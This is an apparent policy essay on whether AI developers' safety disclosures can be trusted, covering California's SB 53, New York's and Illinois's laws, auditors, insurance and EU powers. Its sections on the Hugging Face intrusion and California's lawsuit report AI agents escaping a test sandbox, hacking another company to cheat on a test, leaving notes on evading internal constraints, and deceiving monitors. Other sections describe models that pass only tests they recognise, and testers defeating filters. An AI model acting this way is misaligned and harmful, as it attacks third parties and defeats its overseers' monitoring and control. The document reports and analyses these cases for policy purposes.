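Developers often answer that the science is too young for the precision their critics want, and there is a lot of truth in this. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote, in the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, that AI was speeding up the company's research "but it's hard to say exactly how much". METR was similarly unsure. It thought the true acceleration might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and it repeatedly changed its mind about what might slow progress down. Such uncertainty is a reason to publish the range and the competing methods, as METR did for Sol, rather than just state that the company is below the threshold.

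Secrecy is easier to justify for some safety measures than for others. Charnock and colleagues distinguish the methods a company uses to train good behaviour, which it can generally describe safely, from the filters and monitors that catch bad behaviour. An exact description of a filter could help an attacker, or a misbehaving model, get around it.

Companies can still let trusted outsiders examine such things in private. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave British and American government testers private versions of their filters. The testers found ways past the filters, and the companies used the findings to strengthen them.

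METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic's redactions from METR's investigation in November removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's worry that disclosure would speed up other developers is reasonable if one thinks AI is already advancing too fast. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

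Neither security nor trade secrecy gives a developer good reason to withhold the basic terms of a test. An attacker gains very little from learning whether the testers counted cheating as failure, which test harness they used or what score would have alarmed them.

The developers' best answer may be that they often disclose their own weaknesses. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) picks out two examples. Anthropic revealed that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. It then revised upward its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. It also admitted that its best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning that its models now did too well for the tests to measure further gains.

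Readers could hardly have discovered either fact themselves, so they should give Anthropic credit for disclosing both. If they treat every admission as a scandal, companies will make fewer of them. But an admission should also affect how much readers believe the conclusion. Anthropic still called the risk from automated research low after its best tests had saturated, though it then had less evidence for saying so.

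Outside reviews help, but most so far have appeared on terms that gave the developer some control. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post about Sol. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on private information. Anthropic had the right to veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but redacted nothing. Both companies seem to have behaved well. Still, if a company used its veto, the public might see only the reviews that company liked, much as a bond issuer can publish only its best rating.

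### Could it have come out otherwise?

A reader without access to the company's systems can still ask whether the report could have come out otherwise if the model were dangerous.

Suppose 20 of 100 AI models are dangerous. A good test catches 18 of them and passes all 80 safe models. Of the 82 models that pass, 2 are dangerous, so passing lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 2%. A second test also passes every safe model, but dangerous models can usually recognise it, so it catches only 1 of them. Of the 99 models that pass, 19 are dangerous, so passing lowers the chance only to about 19%. A developer could truthfully announce that its model passed either test, but the public would learn little from a pass on the second.

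OpenAI's test for exceeding permission does reasonably well by this standard, because it had produced an alarming result for Sol. It could catch a dangerous model that behaved the same way in a test as in ordinary use, though perhaps not one that behaved well only when tested. The imaginary developer with the 15% score on a cyberattack does much worse, because it never said what score would have worried it and so could have published the same conclusion about a dangerous model.

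## California's AI transparency law and its first tests

Until 2026, a developer that ignored its own framework or published its system card late had usually broken only a promise. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) turned several of these promises into legal duties when it took effect that January. A developer may release a model without official approval if it publishes certain documents, follows its own framework and does not mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

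### A veto and an expert report

The legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required safety testing of some models before release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI and other large companies opposed it, arguing that it would chill the AI economy, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. The same objection applies to SB 53, which also selects models by size.

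Newsom then turned to a group of academics, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. The group reasoned that companies hold most of the evidence about what their models can do, so a government must make that evidence public before it can write good rules. It cited the tobacco industry as a warning, because cigarette makers knew about the harm they caused long before the public did. The group recommended more disclosure, supported by outside assessments, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents.

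The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) opens with similar findings. It calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" because some developers were not reporting enough voluntarily. The bill makes reporting mandatory but does little to standardise it. According to an analysis prepared for the California State Assembly, it sets no particular standards for the disclosures and simply requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

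The Act also does little to ensure outside assessment. A large developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors and report the extent of their involvement in each new model, but it could truthfully report that they had none. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

### Who must publish what

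The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Ten thousand chips, each performing a quadrillion operations a second, would take about four months to do that many. Anyone who trains or starts to train such a model is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

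| Duty | Who | Deadline | Who can read the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a frontier AI framework | Large developers | Review every year; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Anyone |
| Publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses | All frontier developers | By the time of release | Anyone |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments and their results | Large developers | By the time of release | Anyone |
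| Summarise assessments of risk from using models inside the company | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | State Office of Emergency Services |
| Report a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovering it | State Office of Emergency Services |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

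The deadline for new models addresses delays like those over Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, though Google had called its release experimental. Under the Act, a developer deploys a model by making it available for others to use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company might try to fit an "experimental" release into that exception, but it would struggle to show that a release to millions of ordinary users was mainly for development or evaluation.

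A framework must cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally. The Act lets the developer set each threshold, but it defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. (An earlier draft set the figure at 100 deaths, according to the California State Assembly.) The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control.

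Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator could then check whether a company had redacted something only because it was embarrassing.

The public learns much less about incidents. Reports to the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from California's public records law, and the office produces only an annual summary that leaves out the companies' names. A mining company has to tell investors about an imminent danger order, but an AI developer's customers may never learn that it reported an incident. The legislature exempted the reports because they could contain information that would threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That is a fair reason to keep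 an unrepaired security flaw secret, but a weaker reason to withhold the company's name a year later.

### Holding a company to its own words

The Act's most unusual duty is for a large developer to comply with the framework it has written. If it doesn't, the attorney general can ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The same maximum applies to a large developer that fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or makes a banned statement. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer faces no fine under that clause for ignoring its duties under the Act.

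This arrangement penalises precise commitments. A company that promises two outside tests before every release breaks the law if it releases a model without any, while one that promises to "consider outside tests where appropriate" probably doesn't. Stelling and colleagues had already found frameworks full of such vague phrases, and the Act gives a company's lawyers a new reason to prefer them.

A company can also rewrite a promise it no longer wants to keep. In February 2026, less than two months after the Act took effect, Anthropic removed language implying that it would pause training. The Act requires a company that makes such a change to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but it does not say which version binds the company in the meantime. A developer could weaken its framework on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish its reasons four weeks later,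 then argue that the new version had applied since Monday.

The Act also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. This resembles the duty not to mislead in securities law. But the ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, and there is no equivalent of the investors who sued over Lehman's accounts.

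### Employees who come forward

An employee may know that a company's published statement is misleading long before an outsider could. The Act forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act. It protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, but not to journalists.

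A large developer must also give employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. The developer has to update the employee who made a report every month and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any the employee has accused. In court, an employee needs to show only that speaking up probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action even if the employee had not spoken up.

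These protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who builds training software and happens to find a hidden test result might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect her if she reported a breach of the Act, but she would have less protection for reporting a danger that broke no law.

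### New York's version

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version went well beyond disclosure and would have forbidden large developers to release models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027.

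The main remaining differences between the New York and California laws concern reporting deadlines and supervision. New York will require a developer to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, while California allows 15 days from discovery. New York is also creating an AI office within its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, and its maximum penalty rises from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these two laws with a third in Illinois. All three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

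### Did OpenAI break its own rule?

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity level in the company's framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework calls for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

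OpenAI replied that Midas had misread the framework and that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this autonomy, so the safeguards were not required. OpenAI admitted that the framework was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report published with the model.

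The model's degree of autonomy matters only if OpenAI is right about the rule, because under Midas's interpretation OpenAI broke it regardless. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts. Midas pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks of autonomous work.

OpenAI's reading therefore makes the safeguards depend on a model's autonomy, which the company cannot yet measure well. If a developer has to show only that its tests found no autonomy, rather than that the model has none, a developer with poor tests would rarely have to apply the safeguards.

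Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. Encode sponsored SB 53, according to the California Legislature, so he had an interest in seeing it enforced, but the criticism does not depend on trusting him. OpenAI wrote the framework, classified the model, interpreted the rule and judged whether the model met its conditions. It also published the clarification only when it released the model, so anyone who relied on the framework before then could not have known about the extra condition.

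The Act's good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not failure to follow a framework. If a court adopted Midas's reading, OpenAI's sincere belief in its own interpretation might excuse what it said about compliance, but not the missing safeguards.

The Act contains no guidance on how a court should read an ambiguous framework. In contract cases, judges often interpret an unclear clause against the party that drafted it, and doing the same here would give developers a reason to write clearly. But a framework is a company's own plan, and no customer negotiated it. Developers who feared that courts would penalize them for every loosely worded sentence could respond by promising less.

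Tyler Johnston, who founded Midas, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI transparency laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Hirst and Hossain, in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, report that the office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", whom it would need for a dispute like this one. The office's later public steps against OpenAI concerned a much more serious event.

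### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could hack. The models ran without the filters that normally stop customers from using them for dangerous cyber work. The agents were supposed to be in an isolated environment, but they found a software flaw that let them reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability.

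A letter from fifteen state attorneys general, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), cites Hugging Face's count of more than 17,000 hostile actions, as well as reports that the agents had found logins for four other services. The letter says the agents wanted an answer key so they could cheat on the test. METR, which later investigated, thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked.

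OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible until Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. The letter lists several earlier warnings from news reports. An agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to get around OpenAI's internal constraints. In some earlier tests, monitoring systems had been disconnected.

The fifteen states, which did not include California, told OpenAI to preserve its records and stop testing its models' ability to carry out advanced attacks until it could do so safely. Their demand was understandable, but a developer that stops such tests for long will have less to report in its system cards about one of the most serious dangers.

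### Did the law require a report?

None of this triggered SB 53, according to a report by the news site Politico that The Next Web relays. OpenAI disclosed the intrusion on its own initiative. The Act lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them clearly don't fit the known facts:

- Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury.
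- Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about would have to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage.
- Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

Nothing in the attorneys general's letter suggests that anybody was hurt. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, writes that companies must generally report unauthorised access or loss of control that leads to "injuries or damages". This overstates the rule, because property damage alone does not make either one reportable. If an agent escaped and wiped a company's servers but nobody was injured, the Act would not require the developer to report it as a loss of control.

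The fourth kind, which requires no injury, covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The behaviour does not count if it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

OpenAI could argue that its agents escaped by exploiting a flaw rather than by deceiving anyone, and that they did so during a hacking test. The second argument is weaker because OpenAI designed the test to bring out hacking against a permitted target, and it is doubtful that the test was also "designed to elicit" an escape from OpenAI's control. The agents' ability to break out unnoticed and attack another company for days also looks like good evidence of increased catastrophic risk. The answer probably depends on whether the agents hid what they were doing and whether a court would treat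 that as deception.

Politico's account is a reasonable reading of the Act, but the text does not settle the matter. The Act's definition of a frontier model does not require release, and the incident form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use, so the fact that one of the models was unreleased does not by itself explain the gap. The larger problem is that most of the definition of a reportable incident applies only after people have been hurt. The state's annual summary will also omit any incident that falls outside that definition.

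The other duties could still apply. OpenAI had to explain in its framework how it managed the risks of using models internally, including the risk of a model getting around oversight. If OpenAI failed to do what it promised there, that would be a violation whether or not the intrusion was reportable.

### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

Hugging Face's chief executive called on 3 August for a rule forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August OpenAI, which had not supported SB 53 until Newsom signed it, asked California to strengthen the Act. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity at every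 stage of a model's development.

This would lower the threshold from injury to a breach of someone else's security, which the Hugging Face intrusion would easily have met. But the passage Engadget quotes concerns monitoring, so a developer that monitored its agents closely could catch one breaking into another company and still have no duty to tell the public. The proposal would also move California beyond disclosure regulation, because it would prescribe a precaution as well as ask companies to describe their own.

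Darren Kimura, who runs a company specialising in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the expanded rules could form a "moat" around OpenAI by raising costs for smaller developers, though he accepted that the protections might still be necessary. OpenAI had warned Newsom a year earlier that large firms could absorb compliance costs that new ones often could not. This is a limited worry under the current Act, because its heavier duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, and a start-up that never trains a frontier-scale model has no publication duties under it. The criticism would be much stronger if California extended the new requirements to smaller companies.

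According to The Next Web, Pranav Dixit of Business Insider suggested more cynically that asking for rules would let OpenAI advertise how frighteningly capable its unreleased models were and then take credit for restraining them. Calvin mocked OpenAI's claim to have supported SB 53 but welcomed the proposal, because the idea that a model could be dangerous before release was still new to many policymakers.

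OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, and Politico doubted that there was time to act on it. By early October, Newsom had signed two bills to strengthen AI safeguards and an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

### California sues

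In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the intrusion, and at the end of the month he served OpenAI with a subpoena. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes this as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company. Bonta sued in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November.

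CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. Public nuisance law and the Unfair Competition Law are both much older and broader than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers deceptive business practices in general, so Bonta does not need to show that an event met SB 53's definition of an incident. SB 53 expressly adds to a company's other legal duties, so a developer that had fully complied with it could still lose this case, much as the auditors in the Continental Vending case could not rely on accounting standards alone.

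The state's central claim is that OpenAI published assurances of strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes Bonta's complaint that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". If he can prove that the models did this outside a test designed to provoke it, he may also have evidence of SB 53's fourth kind of incident.

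According to his office, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. The complaint includes a June incident in which an agent broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it had not identified another incident as severe as the Hugging Face one. The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing how the state counts a loss of control, since an agent that briefly opened a forbidden web page would add as much to the total as one that attacked a hospital.

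The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been since July. The company points out that it published a detailed technical report and an independent one it commissioned, notified the organisations affected and briefed Bonta's office several times. It says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. The state says OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about the incidents. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes a passage describing OpenAI's answers to the subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. The two accounts could both be accurate if OpenAI has published a great deal about one incident and very little about the other 79.

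Bonta wants the court to order secure test environments and better monitoring, and to make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he objects to. He is also seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the case might produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side can demand the other's documents before a trial. Such an account would give the public information that SB 53 did not, though a settlement could keep it private.

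No court had tested any of the allegations when the state filed its suit. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the Office of Emergency Services to deliver its first annual summary of incidents by 1 January 2027. The Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions of frontier models and developers by the same date.

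### Can a state make a developer speak?

A lawsuit over another Californian statute could undermine SB 53 altogether. In December 2025 Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, challenged the state's law on training data, which Shen and colleagues criticised for requiring the wrong information. The company argues that compulsory disclosure violates its First Amendment right to free speech. A judge refused to suspend the law, and the company appealed.

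Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that much depends on which test the appeal court applies. California wants the most lenient test, which gives states wide freedom to require disclosure. The lower court chose an intermediate test, which requires the state to show a valid interest in the information. SpaceXAI wants "strict scrutiny", which few laws survive. If the appeal court struck down the law under strict scrutiny, nearly any compulsory disclosure could be at risk, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Even the intermediate test would give developers firmer grounds for a challenge, and a challenge can delay a law long before the case is decided.

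## What regulators can do when compliant figures mislead

If a regulator finds that a firm has followed every reporting rule and still misled its readers, it can tighten the rules, check the firm more closely or take the decision out of the firm's hands. The table lists the main options from lightest to heaviest, and most laws combine several of them.

| Response | An older example | AI in 2025 and 2026 |
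|---|---|---|
| Prescribe the form and method | British life insurers' accounts | A voluntary checklist for chemical and biological tests |
| Ban misleading statements | American securities law | California and Illinois |
| Make a named expert sign | Life insurers' appointed actuaries | Lead auditors in Illinois, from 2028 |
| Require an independent audit | Accounts of American listed companies | Illinois, from 2028 |
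| Let officials question and inspect | New York's insurance department | European Commission, since August 2026 |
| Set a minimum standard | The solvency margin | Very little so far |
| Let officials stop the activity | The Board of Trade's power to ask a court to close an insurer | European Commission, since August 2026 |
| Require prior approval | New medicines | Amodei's proposal of June 2026 |

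### Better forms

A regulator can address missing facts and inconsistent calculations by prescribing a form and a method of calculation. METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted cheating. If every developer had to report the result under all three of METR's rules for counting cheating, readers could compare two models under the same rule.

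Neither California nor Illinois has prescribed a form like this. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law in July 2026, requires large developers to publish machine-readable summaries of their risk assessments. It doesn't specify any figures the summaries must contain, and it only encourages developers to follow the industry's best practices.

The closest thing to a standard reporting form is a voluntary checklist, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025). It sets out 28 criteria in six categories for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, with examples of good reporting. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it because developers' reports often left out what an outsider needs to judge the quality of a test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the criteria to three reports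 from spring 2025, before the checklist existed. Anyone can do the same with a new system card, and the list makes omissions much easier to spot.

Filling in a checklist takes developers little more than staff time, but it can't make a weak test strong. A developer that hardly tried to bring out a model's abilities can say so in the correct box. An expert will then discount the score, but most other readers will just see a low number. Forms also go out of date, as the insurers' did when terminal bonuses became important. McCaslin and colleagues expect to revise their checklist as testing improves, which is easier with a voluntary document than with a statute.

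### A duty not to mislead, and a signature

A general ban on misleading statements covers those that the designers of a disclosure form did not foresee. Its main drawback is that a company can't be sure what a court will find misleading, so its lawyers may advise it to publish less. Illinois has copied the ban in California's SB 53, including the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. In both states only the attorney general can sue for penalties, so the ban will achieve little if that office has nobody who can tell when a safety claim is misleading.

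A state could also require companies to add important information that the form leaves out of their AI safety reports, as securities law does for securities filings. Under that rule, when Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, it might have had to add that its central estimate was just below a twofold speedup.

Requiring an expert's signature gives one person a reason to ask awkward questions, because her reputation is at stake. The requirement costs little, but it works best where a profession can set standards and expel members who ignore them. Parliament could not define an actuary in 1870, and AI safety testing still has no equivalent of the actuarial profession. A signature is worth less when the expert depends on the firm, as Equitable's actuary did when he was also its chief executive.

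Illinois will require the lead auditor of an AI developer to sign the audit report and certify its results. But the penalty clause covers only developers, so the Act itself sets no fine for an auditor who signs a false report. The British Act of 1870, by contrast, made a dishonest actuary liable to a £50 penalty. The Illinois Act also doesn't require anyone at the developer to sign the risk assessments.

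### Annual audits in Illinois

An independent auditor can catch a false figure because she sees the records behind it. From 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to hire one every year, and it defines "large developers" as California does. Neither California nor New York requires such audits, according to a law firm's summary, Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from another firm, predicts that the three states' laws will work as a national standard because developers operate in all three states.

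The auditor is required to have worked with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither she nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays her, but the fee can't depend on what she finds. She may read everything she reasonably needs, including passages that the developer redacted from its public documents. Her report must describe any important breach and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

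The audit covers the part of the Act on frameworks and published reports, which includes the ban on misleading statements. An auditor who found that a system card was misleading would apparently have to report it, which is more useful than checking that each document exists. But she does not have to decide whether a model is safe. If a framework makes only vague promises, she can simply confirm that the company kept them.

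The developer can also require the auditor to read documents on its premises and forbid her to copy them or take notes. These rules protect trade secrets and make it harder for a spy to steal a model, but an auditor without notes will struggle to defend an unwelcome finding six months later. The state may not see the full report. The Act entitles the attorney general and the state's emergency agency to a redacted copy, though another clause keeps any unredacted copy they hold from the public, which implies that they might sometimes get one.

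An annual audit is also slow compared with AI development. A developer that releases a new model every few months could have replaced everything the auditor examined by the time her report appears.

### Voluntary verifiers

California has taken a softer approach. A law that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to decide by January 2028 how it will designate "independent verification organisations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, says the law carries out one of the main recommendations of Newsom's expert group. But the law does not require any developer to hire a verifier.

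An AI developer might hire an auditor to help defend itself in court. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit to a recognised standard is relevant but does not settle the case. The judge in the Continental Vending case told the jury much the same about compliance with accounting principles. This is a sensible compromise, because a court can give weight to a thorough audit and ignore a perfunctory one.

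A companion law regulates the auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell an audit of an AI company's compliance with Californian law without registering with the state (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Auditors can't review systems they helped build, or assign anyone who worked on those systems for the company in the previous 12 months. They must also state what they were unable to examine. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill was meant to have reliable auditors ready in case later laws required audits.

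An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars this only during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for a developer can write a favorable report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

Connecticut is trying out verifiers on a small scale. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's analysis of the bill (2026), the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers to check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, and a policy institute will then evaluate the results. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes such verifiers, reports that Virginia has ordered a study of them. A pilot is a cheap way to find out whether different verifiers reach the same conclusion about the same company.

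The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor for each company and a board committee to oversee safety, but nobody can enforce it in court. Illinois's SB 315 lets a developer comply with federal rules instead of the state's only if the federal rules require equivalent audits, so a voluntary accord would probably not qualify.

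### Verifiers who depend on their customers

In all these schemes the developer picks and pays its own verifier. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) argues that this will make verifiers lenient, as it did the agencies that rated mortgage bonds before the 2008 crisis. Banning payment by result does not solve the problem, because a verifier that fails a big developer may not be hired again the next year.

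Supporters of private verification, such as the law professor Gillian Hadfield, answer that the state can withdraw the licence of a verifier that is too generous. They also think private experts who compete for business will keep up with the technology better than officials could. Weil replies that officials would need deep expertise to spot such a verifier, and that governments with that expertise would have less reason to use private verifiers.

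His criticism applies most strongly to a pass-or-fail certificate that brings legal benefits. It applies less to a published report that explains the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, as Illinois requires, because other experts can criticise the work. A regulator could also choose the auditors and pay them from a levy on the whole industry. Illinois will already charge large developers a share of the cost of running its Act, so a levy would not be a big change. Officials could assign auditors by lot without understanding AI, but they would have to decide who was competent enough to be included.

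The problem may soon matter nationally. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal officials.

### Making an insurer pay for mistakes

Weil would replace the paid verifier with an insurer. Every frontier developer would have to buy insurance against the harm it might do to others. An insurer would lose money on claims if it underestimated the danger and lose the customer to a rival if it exaggerated it, so it would want an accurate assessment. It could also refuse to renew a policy until the developer fixed a fault. Officials would only have to set the minimum cover and check that the insurer could pay.

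He points to Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Fire insurers backed its founding in 1894 because they wanted to know which electrical equipment would cause fires. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but he thinks the arrangement still works because a faulty toaster endangers the people who buy it. Much of the danger from AI, however, falls on people who never bought anything from the developer.

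Insurance can also make a company more careless, since somebody else will pay for its accidents. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers prevent more harm than this carelessness causes. He cites critics who have found insurers charging too little to win customers, or encouraging customers to tick boxes and hide information. Trout still favours compulsory insurance for AI developers, if lawmakers design it carefully. He works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the idea, though he says the company did not fund the research.

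Weil and Trout disagree about which dangers insurance should cover. Weil thinks it suits harms that are reasonably likely, and concedes that premiums will hardly reflect extreme disasters, because the insurer would go bankrupt long before it had paid for one. If a developer has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected loss is $100 million a year. But an insurer with $10 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $1 million a year. Halving the risk would be worth $50 million a year to the public but would save the insurer only $500,000 a year.

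Trout wants the insurance mandate to focus on catastrophes, because customers already push companies to prevent ordinary product accidents. He proposes that one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, cover the few largest developers. A company could not use a "pure captive", an insurer it owns. A mutual would give each developer a reason to worry about its rivals' precautions, since all of them would pay for an accident. But its funds would still be limited. Weil suggests making every frontier developer pay part of the damages that any one of them cannot cover, as American law does with nuclear reactors.

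An insurer of rare catastrophes, like a new Victorian life office, could look rich for years even if its premiums were too low. Someone would have to check its solvency, and the cases of the Albert and the Equitable show how hard that can be.

Insurers don't seem eager to cover AI risks. Sellers reports in *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* that in January 2026 a body that drafts standard insurance policies introduced forms that exclude them. Simon Hughes of the insurer Cowbell Cyber told him that compulsory audits would help insurers by removing "the guesswork". If Hughes is right, compulsory insurance will need audits too. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had any record of losses, and could charge more where the evidence was thin.

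### Officials and outsiders who can look inside

Officials who have the power to question a company can ask about things no form anticipated, such as under what conditions Equitable's reinsurance would fail to pay. The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission this kind of power over companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026.

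The Commission can demand documents from a developer. If these don't show whether the developer has complied, or if the Commission wants to investigate a large-scale risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also ask for the source code. A developer that refuses or supplies misleading information faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

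These powers are expensive to use well because the Commission needs staff who could earn far more at the companies they question, and it has to keep what they learn secure. The Commission might also fail to use the powers. Equitable's regulators had much of the information they needed, but they accepted the company's answers or did not ask questions.

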